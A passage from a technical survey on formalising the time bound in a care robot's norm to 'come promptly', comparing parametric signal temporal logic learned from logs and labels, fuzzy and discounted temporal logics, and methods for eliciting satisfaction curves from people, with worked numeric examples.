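This is zero at r = 0, rises to a peak just above zero and then falls away again. A larger β moves the peak closer to zero. For "eventually", the score includes a weight that shrinks as the interval grows. For F[0,k] the weight is

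2/(1 + e^(γ(k+1)))

If γ is 0.01, the weight is about 0.57 at k = 90, 0.16 at k = 240 and 0.005 at k = 600. For the five waits, any k below 90 makes the formula false and the score negative, while any k above 90 lowers the weight, so other things being equal the best value is 90. "Always" has the opposite weight, which favours longer intervals. The user chooses β and γ, which determine whether the tool tightens times or thresholds more. This method still involves a choice between coming early and staying long, but the choice is harder to spot in a coefficient than in a list of priorities.

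For a single k, none of this is necessary because the answer is the longest wait. The method helps when there are many parameters. Jha and colleagues fitted templates with up to 24 parameters, and their smooth score made learning 30 to 100 times faster than a method that does not use slopes. The slower method did not finish within an hour on templates with more than 18 parameters.

One experiment with TeLEx resembles the norm "when a resident calls, come promptly". Two simulated agents guard a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Intruders appear at any of eight places, never more than two at a time, and each agent heads for the nearest one. After 1,000 steps of simulation, TeLEx learned that the longest time between an intruder's appearance and an agent's arrival was 39.001 steps. This figure results from the size of the grid, the places where intruders appear and the rule of going to the nearest one,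 not from any instruction to respond within 39 steps. It describes what the agents do, which leaves open whether such a figure can also be used to set what they ought to do.

Jha and colleagues propose using learned formulas as rules. They suggest extracting relations between speed and steering from good human driving and enforcing them on self-driving cars. For example, from 221 seconds of driving on a main road near San Francisco, the tool learned that the car's speed stayed at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle was above 0.2 or below −0.2. They had restricted that limit in advance to between 15 and 25, so the number came partly from people. In all five formulas learned from the driving data, the time intervals were fixed and the tool fitted only thresholds on speed, angle or torque.

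### Learning from arrivals that someone has judged

A log of arrivals gives only a lower limit for k, but judgments of whether each arrival was prompt can supply an upper one. Suppose a nurse reviews the five calls and labels the waits of 20, 35, 40 and 50 seconds as prompt and the wait of 90 seconds as late. Any k from 50 up to, but not including, 90 then agrees with every label. The 90-second wait, which set the lower limit before the calls were labelled, now sets the upper one.

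The labels still leave a gap of 40 seconds, which presumably contains most of the borderline cases. More labelled calls would narrow the gap only if the nurse labels them consistently. Suppose instead that the nurse calls the 50-second wait late and the other four prompt, including the one of 90 seconds. No single bound fits those labels, because the formula accepts the 90-second arrival only if k is at least 90, and it then also accepts the 50-second arrival.

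*Learning Specifications for Labelled Patterns*, by Basset, Dang and colleagues, deals with such conflicts by letting the user set one limit on false positives and another on false negatives. In the care home, a false positive is an arrival that the formula counts as prompt and the nurse does not, and a false negative is the reverse. Raising k can only add false positives and remove false negatives, so the values of k that meet both limits, if there are any, form a single range, which a variant of binary search can find. The method can also work out which pairs of limits are achievable. With the nurse's second set of labels, k can be chosen to give either one false positive and no false negatives or one false negative and no false positives, but no value gives a perfect match. A home whose main concern is residents left waiting would choose the second option.

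Basset and colleagues tested the method on heartbeat recordings in which annotations mark the normal beats. They wanted a formula that would mark the normal beats in new recordings. Because the signal is continuous, they also had to define what counts as one error, and they chose to count mismatches at least a chosen time apart. The care home doesn't have this difficulty, since calls are separate events.

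Some methods also learn the form of the formula from labels. Bartocci and colleagues describe one that looks for rules of the type "if this cause, then that effect". It first finds an effect near the end of the recordings that separates good traces from bad, then looks for a cause that predicts it. Another method builds a decision tree that tests a simple STL formula at each branching point. Such trees can grow large and fit chance patterns in the training data, though pruning helps. For norms, learning the form loses much of PSTL's appeal, because people who know the norm no longer decide what it is about.

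Using labels is much closer to asking people for the bound, since it now depends on what somebody thinks of each arrival. But the nurse only judges individual arrivals and never has to name a number.

### A separate bound for each kind of call

The nurse's second set of labels may be perfectly sensible. Perhaps the waits of 20 and 50 seconds followed falls, and the other three followed requests for a newspaper. Then 50 seconds was too slow for a fall, and 90 was fine for a newspaper. The designer can put the difference into the template:

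G((call ∧ fall) → F[0,k1] arrive) ∧ G((call ∧ ¬fall) → F[0,k2] arrive)

The labels now fit without error. The bound for falls, k1, is at least 20 but less than 50 seconds, and the bound for other calls, k2, is at least 90 seconds. A program can fit the two numbers separately and then check them as one formula. The driving formulas from TeLEx already contain such conditions, since they limit speed only while the car is turning sharply.

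Each added condition leaves fewer calls for learning each time bound. After one split, only two calls remain to set the bound for falls. Splitting further by time of day and the resident's health would leave most combinations with no calls. The robot must also be able to detect which condition holds when a call comes in. If a resident presses the same button after a fall as for a newspaper, the robot can't use the finer formula.

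When nobody has recorded the circumstances, a program can look for groups in the behaviour itself. *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) first reduces each trace to the parameter values that it only just satisfies. A standard clustering program then groups traces whose values lie close together, and the method draws a box around each group and translates it into a formula. In the care home, each call reduces to its wait. A program asked for two groups would probably put 20, 35, 40 and 50 seconds together and leave 90 on its own. The formula for the first group would hold when the carer arrives after 20 to 50 seconds.

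In the invented history above, these groups are wrong. The calls answered after 20 and 50 seconds were for falls, but they are grouped with two requests for a newspaper. Waiting times alone are not enough to identify the circumstances when both kinds of call get quick and slow answers. The 90-second wait might also be a lapse, which would need no bound of its own.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example in which the groups differ in quality. They recorded the paths of cars changing lane and used a template with two open numbers, one for how far a car strays from its intended path and one for how long after the lane change it does so. This produced three groups of cars, those that followed the path well, those that failed to follow it at all, and those that followed it but swung out too far. The designer can recognise these as a good controller, a broken one and one that needs tuning.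 The template's groups were more meaningful than those from a common method that compares the shapes of the curves, which had put a large swing in the same group as a small one. But a designer still had to identify the good group, and it would have been a mistake to learn a bound from each group and call all three norms.

When a template has two or more parameters, a trace only just satisfies it along a front of parameter values, and the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues has to pick one point on that front. One way is to rank the parameters, much as Jin and colleagues do. A follow-up, *Time Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (2018), avoids the ranking by comparing entire fronts. Two traces count as similar if every point on one front lies near some point on the other. One of its examples is a template for traffic slowing down, "Between time τ and 20, the car speed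 is always less than h", where the parameters are the start of the slow period, τ, and the speed bound, h.

### Learned time bounds in robotics

In much of the robotics work that combines demonstrations with STL, people supply the time bounds. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) use formulas to rank demonstrations, then train a robot on the ranked set. In one example, the user specifies that the robot must reach its goal within nine steps, and the demonstrations are measured against that limit.

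In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) learn the time bounds. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, watches a video of a task and lists the events in order. It then writes a set of PSTL templates, leaving the numbers blank, as instructed. One template for pushing a cube requires that the cube start moving towards the goal, reach it within h_goal and come to rest within h_settle after that. The numbers come from successful runs by the robot that will do the task. The researchers use 70% of these runs to fit the numbers and 30% to test the finished formulas. The formulas then provide the reward for training the robot.

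Asarin and colleagues would use the longest delay as the bound. Atasever and colleagues instead use a quantile, a value that a chosen share of the delays do not exceed, so that an extreme run does not set the bound. They give the 95th percentile as an example for thresholds and apply the same principle to times. The 95th percentile of the five waits is 82 seconds by the usual interpolation, so the carer who took 90 seconds would count as having broken the norm. Whether this result is right depends on if the slow answer was an outlier or an acceptable response to a minor request.

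Robots trained in this way succeeded at some point in 85.8% of attempts across four manipulation tasks, compared with 81.5% using the simulator's own reward and 65.0% using a reward program that a language model wrote directly. The exception was a task in which the robot had to stand a peg upright and let go. It got the peg upright in 59% of attempts, but the peg was still standing at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues trace the failure to a fitted tolerance that counted the peg as upright when it leaned by up to 15.9 degrees, although it tips over at 11.8. A time bound fitted to successful runs could be too loose in the same way. Testing it on more successful runs would not help much, because they can expose a bound that is too strict but would easily satisfy one that is too loose.

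They use the video to learn which events matter and in what order, but use the robot's own runs to learn how long each step may take. This is sensible when a person demonstrates a task to a robot with a different body. But if the care robot learned this way from a video of a nurse hurrying to a bedside, it would learn from the video to go to the bedside but not how quickly, so the video would not help it learn what "promptly" means.

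No study seems to have learned the time bound of a social norm, such as how soon to answer a call, by fitting PSTL to recorded behaviour. Some work comes close. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) infers temporal-logic rules from agents' behaviour in settings that involve chance, and scores candidate rules partly by how badly the behaviour violates them. *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Navigation* (2023) uses recordings of human crowds to train a two-legged robot to walk among people, but its STL rules cover safety requirements that the researchers added because the recordings do not explicitly contain them. STL has also been used in areas where researchers could easily learn a norm from behaviour. *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference* (2023) cites work on mining road traffic rules with STL,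 and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites work on handovers between people and robots.

Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a program can fit a single k by subtracting the time of each call from the time of the arrival and keeping the largest result. A study would also need a log of people following the norm that records what each call was about and, ideally, someone's opinion of whether each arrival was soon enough.

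## Grading lateness with fuzzy temporal logic

A time bound learned from carers is as sharp as an invented one. If the bound is 120 seconds, arriving after 121 counts the same as never arriving. Yet a resident who waits 121 seconds is hardly worse off than one who waits 120, and few people would say the robot had behaved differently in kind. Fuzzy temporal logic reflects this intuition by giving "the robot came promptly" a degree of truth that falls as the delay grows.

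In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) argue the general point that a bounded "eventually" divides the future into finitely many zones, and a formula is either true or false in each, whereas the difference between near and far is gradual. Adding more bounds would create more zones, but the boundaries between them would still be sharp.

A gradual curve also reduces the effect of a designer's mistakes. Suppose a sharp limit should have been 130 seconds and the designer wrote 120. Every arrival between 120 and 130 seconds then counts as a complete failure when it should have counted as a complete success. The earlier curve for "prompt" falls in a straight line from 1 at 60 seconds to 0 at 300. If the designer puts that whole curve ten seconds too early, no arrival's degree changes by more than 10/240, or about 0.04.

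### Combining truth degrees

A norm covers many calls, so a fuzzy logic needs versions of "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" that work on numbers. Logicians call a fuzzy "and" a t-norm. The order and grouping of its inputs must not matter, raising an input must never lower the result, and combining a value with 1 must leave that value unchanged. A fuzzy "or", or t-conorm, meets the same conditions with 0 in place of 1. Many operations qualify. Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, in *Fuzzy Time in Linear Temporal Logic*, compare four systems:

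| | Zadeh | Gödel-Dummett | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | smaller of a, b | smaller of a, b | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a × b |
| a or b | larger of a, b | larger of a, b | a + b, but at most 1 | a + b − ab |
| not a | 1 − a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 − a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |
| if a then b | larger of 1 − a, b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1 − a + b, but at most 1 | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |

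All four reduce to ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. They also agree about a single call, provided that "call" is either fully true or fully false. If the resident calls, the if-then sentence has the same truth degree as the arrival. Otherwise, it has degree 1.

The three operations give different scores once there are two calls. In the trace from the first table, the robot took 90 seconds and then 240, which score 0.875 and 0.25 on the curve. "Always" joins all moments with "and", so the trace scores 0.25 with the minimum, about 0.22 with the product and 0.125 with Łukasiewicz's operation. Longer records widen the gap. If the robot answers forty calls, each after 66 seconds, each arrival scores 0.975. The minimum is then 0.975, the product is about 0.36, and Łukasiewicz's operation gives 0, the same score as for a robot that ignored a call altogether. The minimum depends only on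 the worst delay, while Łukasiewicz's operation adds up the shortfalls, so choosing between them means deciding whether many trivial delays amount to a serious one.

Rules such as "alert a nurse only if the robot has not come promptly" negate "promptly", which PROMPT-LTL could not do. Fuzzy logics can, but their results differ greatly. An arrival after 299 seconds is prompt to degree 1/240. In Zadeh's and Łukasiewicz's systems, it is therefore "not prompt" to degree 0.996, as one would expect. In the other two, it is "not prompt" to degree 0 because it is prompt to a degree above 0, so the rule would forbid the alert.

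### Fuzzy facts in crisp time

Early work on monitoring robots with fuzzy temporal logic graded what the robot did but not when it did it. This work grew out of the system in Kabanza and Ben Lamine's *Specifying Failure and Progress Conditions in a Behavior-Based Robot Programming System*, which used ordinary temporal logic, without degrees of truth, to detect when a mobile robot was in trouble. For example, a robot that enters a U-shaped obstacle can go back and forth forever because one of its programs steers it towards the target and another away from the wall. A short formula about the target switching sides behind the robot can detect this. Another condition requires the robot to fulfil every delivery request within 20 seconds. The monitor updates each condition as new states arrive, so it need not store the robot's history.

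The same two researchers published a fuzzy version in 2000. As Frigeri and colleagues describe it, basic statements take values from 0 to 1, "and" takes the minimum of the values it joins, and "or" takes the maximum. The temporal operators keep their old structure, so "always p" takes the lowest value p ever has, and "eventually p" takes the highest.

Suppose a robot that stops two metres from the bed counts as "near" to degree 0.5. "Eventually near" then has degree 0.5 whether the robot took five seconds or five hours to get there, because the logic lowers the degree for stopping short but not for being late. It also makes no allowance for rare exceptions, so a single power cut reduces the degree of "there was no power cut this week" to 0. Lamine and Kabanza attach weights to the states in the history, but they set these empirically for each application, so the logic still has no operator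 that means "soon".

Interest in fuzzy readings of temporal logic continues. *Time to Reason* (2026) uses one for neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with symbolic rules.

### Operators for "soon" and "almost always"

Frigeri and colleagues designed fuzzy-time temporal logic (FTL) to put degrees into time itself. The designer supplies an avoiding function, η, which sets the penalty for each step of delay or each exception. It has the value 1 at 0, falls with every step until it reaches 0 at some number n, and stays there. The truth degree of "soon arrive" is

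(arrive at step 1 × η(0)) ⊕ (arrive at step 2 × η(1)) ⊕ … ⊕ (arrive at step n × η(n − 1))

where ⊕ is whichever fuzzy "or" the designer has chosen. Arriving at the next step costs nothing, and each further step costs more. The formula ignores the present moment, so a robot that is already at the bedside when the resident calls, and leaves at once, scores 0.

Other operators use η to tolerate other shortcomings. "Within t steps" allows a small overrun, "lasts t steps" allows stopping slightly early, and "almost always" allows a few exceptions. To score "almost always", the evaluator drops the j worst moments and multiplies the result by η(j), choosing the j that gives the highest score.

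Suppose η is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for 0 to 5 steps or exceptions. The norm "wait a while before you knock again" can then require that, after a knock, the absence of knocking lasts t steps. A second knock that comes two steps too soon scores 0.5, and one that comes five steps too soon scores 0. "Almost always" works similarly. A robot that misses two calls in a day and answers the rest scores 0.5, and one that misses five scores 0. These scores are the same whether there were ten calls or a thousand, because η depends on the number of exceptions, not their share. Over an endless run, even a robot that misses one call a year ends up with 0, so the operator makes more sense for a day or a week.

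### How staying can hide a late arrival

Suppose the robot arrives at the third step and stays. If "arrive" means "the robot is less than a metre from the resident", then "arrive" is true at steps 3, 4 and 5, so "soon arrive" combines the values η(2) = 0.5, η(3) = 0.3 and η(4) = 0.2. Taking the maximum gives 0.5. The product system gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.72. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds the three values and gives 1, the highest possible score.

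| Robot arrives at step, then stays | Maximum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the product and Łukasiewicz systems, every extra moment at the bedside raises the robot's score for having come soon, although staying longer does not make its arrival any sooner. Shorter time steps make this worse. With one-second steps, "within 60 steps" and η(n) = 1 − n/240 reproduce the curve that starts falling at 60 seconds and reaches 0 at 300. A robot that arrives after 240 seconds and stays scores 0.25 with the maximum. It scores more than 0.999 with the product system and 1 with Łukasiewicz's, because sixty small values accumulate before the curve reaches 0.

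One repair is to make "arrive" true only at the moment the robot reaches the bedside. Only one term is then above 0, and the three systems agree. However, a robot that arrives late and returns even later would still get credit for both visits under two of the systems. It seems safer to use the maximum inside "soon", whatever the rest of the formula uses.

Frigeri and colleagues already use the maximum as the "or" in "almost always", because with Łukasiewicz's "or" the operator would often evaluate to 1 almost regardless of what happened. They keep the general "or" in "soon" and "within". But they warn that Łukasiewicz's operation can "saturate", and recommend the maximum for a formula in which many bad days could otherwise add up to a good one. Adding is sometimes right, though. In their vending machine example, inserting 20 cents twice should differ from inserting it once, but an "and" based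 on the minimum gives both the same value.

### Which step counts as late in "within"

Anyone who implements FTL also has to deal with an inconsistency in "within". By its definition, an arrival up to step t gets full credit, an arrival at step t + 1 gets η(1), the next gets η(2), and so on. *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2012), the preprint, then offers a supposedly equivalent formula: "eventually in the next t steps, or soon, counted from step t + 1". The journal version repeats it. The two do not match, as a robot that is at the bedside for only one step makes clear (here t = 2):

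| Arrival at step | Definition | Supposed equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The second formula treats an arrival one step late as a complete failure and an arrival two steps late as perfect, which nobody can have intended. For t ≥ 1, the formula that matches the definition is F[0,t−1] arrive ∨ Xᵗ⁻¹ Soon arrive, where ∨ is the fuzzy "or" and Xᵗ⁻¹ moves the starting point t − 1 steps ahead. The definition also fits the journal article's example of an electricity network, where "within 1" and "soon" are almost interchangeable. Implementers should use the definition.

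### Discounting, where sooner is always better

Almagor and colleagues instead grade delay by discounting, an idea from economics in which a later benefit counts for less. Their η must fall at every step and approach 0 without ever reaching it. Examples are λⁱ, for some λ between 0 and 1, and 1/(i + 1). The value of the discounted "eventually", F_η arrive, is the highest value of η(i) × arrive over all future steps i. Because the operator takes the highest value rather than the sum, a robot cannot make up for arriving late by staying at the bedside.

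The two approaches differ most at the ends of the curve. The table compares the earlier curve with a discount that halves every 120 seconds:

| Delay | Full credit to 60 s, none from 300 s | Discount halving every 120 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 | 0.94 |
| 60 s | 1 | 0.71 |
| 120 s | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 240 s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 600 s | 0 | 0.03 |

Under discounting, only an instant arrival gets the full score, and a robot can always improve its score by going faster. This is a doubtful reading of "promptly", since a carer who comes after 30 seconds has surely complied in full, and a robot that rushes down a corridor to save five seconds may knock somebody over. Discounting handles long delays better than FTL, because it still rewards a late robot for coming now instead of in an hour. FTL's curve is flat after 300 seconds, so a robot that has already taken that long gains nothing by coming.

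A designer can specify a grace period followed by a decline that never ends, because Almagor and colleagues keep the ordinary operators next to the discounted ones. For example, the designer can write a formula that means "arrive within 60 steps or, counting from step 60, arrive with a discount".

The norm G(call → F_η arrive) gets the value of the longest delay in the run, and a system gets the value of its worst run. The robot that doubled its response time with each call therefore scores 0, even though it satisfied plain "eventually".

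The logic can also combine the earlier considerations of coming soon and staying long into a single score. Almagor and colleagues describe a disk-repair procedure that should start often and, once started, run for a long time. They write the second requirement as "not soon terminated", with its own discount μ. For the care robot, the formula would be F_η(arrive ∧ ¬F_μ leave). In the log of the carer who fetched a blanket, the first visit began after 90 seconds and lasted 30, and the second began after 150 seconds and lasted 300. If both discounts halve every 120 seconds, the first visit scores 0.09 and the second 0.35. If μ instead halves every 10 seconds, so that even a short stay counts for nearly as much as a long one, the first scores 0.52 and the second 0.42, so which visit scores higher depends on the designer's choice of μ.

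To check a model of a robot, a program tests whether the system's value is at least a given threshold. The threshold keeps the task finite because delays only matter up to a certain length. If the discount halves every 120 steps and the threshold is 0.25, any arrival after step 240 has a value below the threshold, so the program need not track the delay beyond that point. For exponential discounts such as λⁱ, model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some problems undecidable, even with a single discounting function.

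### Reasoning about vague periods

Norms can mention vague periods as well as vague delays, as in "do not vacuum in the evening". Schockaert and De Cock (2007), in *Temporal Reasoning about Fuzzy Intervals*, represent such a period as a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and later falls back to 0. They ask whether a set of statements about vague periods can all be true together.

Schockaert and De Cock take their example from websites about Picasso. One dates the beginning of Analytical Cubism to a painting from 1909, another dates it to 1908, and a third dates the beginning of Cubism as a whole to a painting from 1907. Since Analytical Cubism was the first stage of Cubism, these statements conflict if each period has a sharp beginning. They break the information into 17 statements and weaken some of them to "true at least to this degree". Lowering three of the statements to 0.5 and leaving the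 others at 1 is enough to resolve the conflict.

To compute this, they allow only certain degrees, such as multiples of 0.25. Each curve then becomes four nested ordinary intervals, containing the times that belong to the period to a degree of at least 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Statements about degrees become inequalities between the end points of these intervals, which existing programs can solve. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Many kinds of reasoning about sharp intervals are also NP-complete, so vagueness does not make the problem harder in this sense.

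A program can also handle a large class of statements in polynomial time. The class includes "A began before B" to degree 1, but not "A began before B at least to degree 0.5". Several arrangements of the stacked intervals would make the weaker statement true, so the program may have to try many combinations of these arrangements.

Schockaert and De Cock use Łukasiewicz's operations, which did worst with "soon", because they want similar curves to give similar results. In one of their examples, a tiny change to a curve lowers the degree of "A began before B" from 1 to 0 with the minimum or the product, but only to 0.9 with Łukasiewicz's operation. The best choice of operations therefore depends on what the formula has to measure.

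These results do not apply to FTL, and Frigeri and colleagues left the verification of whole systems in FTL to future work. Scoring a recorded trace is much easier. Evaluating even "almost always" takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the length of the trace.

### From a degree to a decision

When a norm has a fuzzy value of 0.6, a robot needs a rule for turning that number into an action. Assadi and Inverardi provide one for their curtain norm, which says that when the user is undressed, the robot may open the curtains only if the user is "highly distressed".

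Being dressed depends on values that the user assigns to clothes, for example 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers and 0.1 for socks. The user counts as dressed if the values add up to at least 0.8, so a top and trousers are enough but a top and socks are not. For distress, the program works in steps:

1. It converts age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into degrees for categories such as "old" or "high".
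2. Rules assign each combination of categories a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.
3. Each rule gets a weight equal to the lowest degree among its conditions.
4. The weighted average of the levels is the distress score.

In the worked case, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. At 0.59, it would have kept them shut. Because the action is still yes or no, a small difference in heart rate can determine whether the robot keeps the curtains shut for privacy or opens them for daylight.

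A threshold has the same effect on "promptly". On the curve that falls from 60 seconds to 300, a truth degree of at least 0.6 means an arrival within 156 seconds. The simpler formula F[0,156] would give exactly the same verdicts, and with either one, the complaint that a single second decides the verdict returns at 157 seconds. Degrees are therefore useful only if something uses them before a threshold is applied.

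A robot can use these scores in planning by picking the plan with the best score, rather than only checking whether a plan is prompt enough. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) takes this approach, searching for schedules with close to the best possible value in a logic with discounting. A robot that has missed the 156-second mark then still scores higher by arriving after 170 seconds than after 200.

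When the robot compares plans, however, the choice of "and" affects how it treats people. Suppose two residents call at the same moment. Under one plan they wait 60 and 240 seconds, with truth degrees of 1 and 0.25. Under another they both wait 180 seconds, with truth degrees of 0.5 each. The second plan scores higher under the minimum (0.5 to 0.25), the first scores higher under Łukasiewicz's "and" (0.25 to 0), and the two tie under the product (0.25 each). The meaning of "promptly" doesn't determine which of these rankings is right.

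Degrees are also useful when different decisions need different thresholds. A home might alert a nurse when the degree drops below 0.5, which happens after 180 seconds, and report a fault to the manufacturer when it drops below 0.25, after 240 seconds. Separate deadlines could do the same, but a single curve keeps the nurse's alert ahead of the fault report when someone later adjusts the curve for falls or for night-time.

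### Who chooses the curve

A curve needs a value for every delay, while a crisp deadline needs only one number. Designers mostly choose the curve's values themselves. In *Enriching interactive explanations with fuzzy temporal constraint networks*, Canabal-Juanatey, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024) built a virtual assistant for tourists that reasons about phrases such as "about 35 minutes". Their curve for that phrase rises from 0 at 20 minutes to 1 at 30, stays there until 40 and falls to 0 at 50. They assume this shape for simplicity. Assadi and Inverardi take their heart-rate ranges from published medical information, but they defined the three distress levels themselves.

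Frigeri and colleagues call their semantics arbitrary but argue that it is reasonable because the forgiving operators always score at least as high as their strict counterparts. This is true of every function η that meets their conditions, so it does not help anyone choose one. In their electricity example, an appliance should be available "almost always" during the day, and η(n) is e^(−(n/20)²) up to 20 minutes of exceptions and 0 after that. Four bad minutes reduce the score to 0.96, sixteen to 0.53, and twenty to 0.37. The twenty-first takes it to 0, so the curve still has a sharp limit, and the score drops more there than at any other minute.

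Schockaert and De Cock answer this kind of worry by arguing that the exact degrees matter little. They see no real reason why 1 January 1907 should belong to Picasso's Rose period to degree 0.8 and not 0.75 or 0.85. They say the order of the degrees matters most, such as which of two dates fits the period better. This answer works well for historical periods, where the order is informative. It helps less with "promptly", because every falling curve puts delays in the same order, and a designer already knows that sooner is better, or at least no worse.

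The exact values matter once the robot has to weigh delay against something else, such as another resident's call or the risk of spilling hot soup. Each second saved is worth the same on the straight slope from 60 to 300 seconds, while the first seconds are worth the most with discounting. People's judgements of lateness may follow either shape or neither. The choice of curve affects how long residents wait and what risks the robot takes to shorten the wait, so residents and staff have a better claim to make it than the programmer. Some researchers have asked users to draw the curve themselves.

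## Asking people for the time bound

The norm exists to protect residents, and they can say from experience when a wait for help becomes too long. The smallest bound that a controller can guarantee reflects what the robot can do, and a bound learned from carers' arrival times may mostly reflect how busy the carers were. If residents say that four minutes is too long to sit on the floor after a fall, they could still be right even if carers usually took five. They can also mention things that no log contains, such as that a delay is easier to bear once somebody has answered over the intercom.

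People often say "promptly" because they have no number in mind. Someone who has to name one may make it up, so it matters a lot how the question is asked.

### Drawing satisfaction over time

An alternative to asking for a number is to ask for a curve of satisfaction over time. Sucker, Neubauer and Henrich (2024), in *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions*, represent instructions such as "Prepare some food in about ten minutes!" as fuzzy skills. A fuzzy skill records how long the job takes, details such as which object to handle, and a satisfaction function, which gives the user's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, for each possible start time. For the care robot, the arrival time matters, so the curve has to shift earlier by the length of the trip. If satisfaction starts to fall when the robot arrives after 120 seconds, and the trip takes 80, it starts to fall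 when the robot leaves after 40.

With one instruction, the robot can start at the time that gives the most satisfaction. When several instructions compete, the scheduler looks for start times that maximise the product of the satisfactions without overlapping jobs. Suppose two residents each want tea in ten minutes, and each pot takes the robot four minutes. Both residents are fully satisfied with a start between 9 and 11 minutes, and their satisfaction falls linearly to 0 at 5 and 15 minutes.

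| Start times | Satisfaction | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 11 min | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 and 12 min | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 9 and 13 min | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The product is higher when the inconvenience is shared more evenly, whereas the sum would be 1.5 in every row. Sucker and colleagues multiply so that one barely acceptable start time counts heavily against the whole plan. If one satisfaction is 0, the product is 0 no matter when the other jobs start, so they suggest keeping every value slightly above 0. The time needed to try every combination grows exponentially with the number of jobs, so for larger plans they propose approximate methods such as hill climbing, which keeps shifting the start times as long as the product rises.

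In an online study to find out what people's curves look like, 32 participants each read 14 instructions, such as "The assignment should start in 30 minutes!", and drew their satisfaction along a one-hour timeline. Most instructions combined "in", "after" or "before the next" with a time of one, 10 or 30 minutes, sometimes with "approximately" added. One said "now" and one said "soon". Half the participants read that a robot would do the work, and the other half read that a person would. All read that the helper was already busy and could not start exactly on time.

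The researchers took the median of the drawn curves at each moment and fitted simple shapes to the result. For the "in" instructions, trapezoids, which have a flat top and straight slopes on either side, fitted better than the bell curves the researchers had expected. The errors ranged from 0.084 to 0.206 for trapezoids and from 0.221 to 0.890 for bell curves. This gives some support to the straight slopes that designers often choose for convenience.

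The "before" instructions are the closest to "come promptly". Median satisfaction stayed at its highest until the stated time, then dropped abruptly. The flat part counts against discounting, under which sooner is always better. The abrupt drop suggests that people treat an explicit limit as nearly crisp. "Wait a while before you knock again" is more like the "after" instructions, for which satisfaction rose steeply at the stated time and then slowly declined. The researchers had expected it to stay level, but participants apparently took "after ten minutes" to mean not much later than that. A formula that only forbids knocking too early omits the expectation that the knock will come soon after the wait.

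People also tolerated a wider range of start times when the job was further in the future. The researchers measured the width of each median curve by its variance, which grew from 0.197 for "now" to 1.63 for "in 30 minutes". Part of this increase occurs because nobody can start earlier than "now", so that curve has only one side.

The comparison between robots and people was inconclusive. Participants drew wider curves for robots in 12 of the 14 cases, which suggests more patience with robots. But when they rated a start that was three minutes late, the most common rating was the lowest one for robots and the middle one for people. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), and each group had only 16 members. Still, the same person may appear more or less patient depending on whether they draw a curve or rate a single delay.

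The participants were mostly students and employees of the University of Bayreuth, all between 21 and 35 years old, and 26 of the 32 were men. They judged an unnamed "assignment" because the researchers wanted general results and expected the type of task to affect satisfaction considerably. Applying the curves to an 85-year-old who needs help getting to the toilet would be rash. The study also provides little evidence about vague words, because "soon" was the only instruction without a definite time. Sucker and colleagues report no separate result for it and leave such instructions to future work. Their trapezoids can help a designer decide how much leeway to allow around a stated time, but a norm that says "promptly" doesn't include one.

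### Narrowing the range with yes-or-no questions

Many residents would find it hard to draw a curve with a mouse, but most can say whether a given wait would be acceptable. Suppose a resident is sure that 40 seconds is prompt and that 360 seconds is not. That leaves a range of 320 seconds, and each question about the midpoint halves it:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
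| Is 200 seconds prompt? | yes | 200–360 s | 160 s |
| Is 280 seconds prompt? | no | 200–280 s | 80 s |
| Is 240 seconds prompt? | no | 200–240 s | 40 s |
| Is 220 seconds prompt? | yes | 220–240 s | 20 s |
| Is 230 seconds prompt? | no | 220–230 s | 10 s |

Five answers narrow a 320-second range to 10 seconds, and n answers narrow it to 320/2ⁿ seconds. This is the same binary search that can fit k to a log, except that a person gives the verdicts.

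The last few answers are probably guesses, since hardly anyone can imagine the difference between 220 and 230 seconds. A mistaken first answer matters more. If the resident wrongly says no to 200 seconds but answers correctly after that, the next four answers are all yes and the search ends between 190 and 200 seconds. A run of identical answers is therefore a reason to repeat the first question.

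It would help to allow "I'm not sure" as an answer. The program can then run two searches, one for the longest wait that is clearly prompt and one for the shortest that is clearly late. If these end at about 120 and 270 seconds, the designer can keep the borderline cases visible by using the two figures as the ends of a falling slope or as the limits of a range with no verdict.

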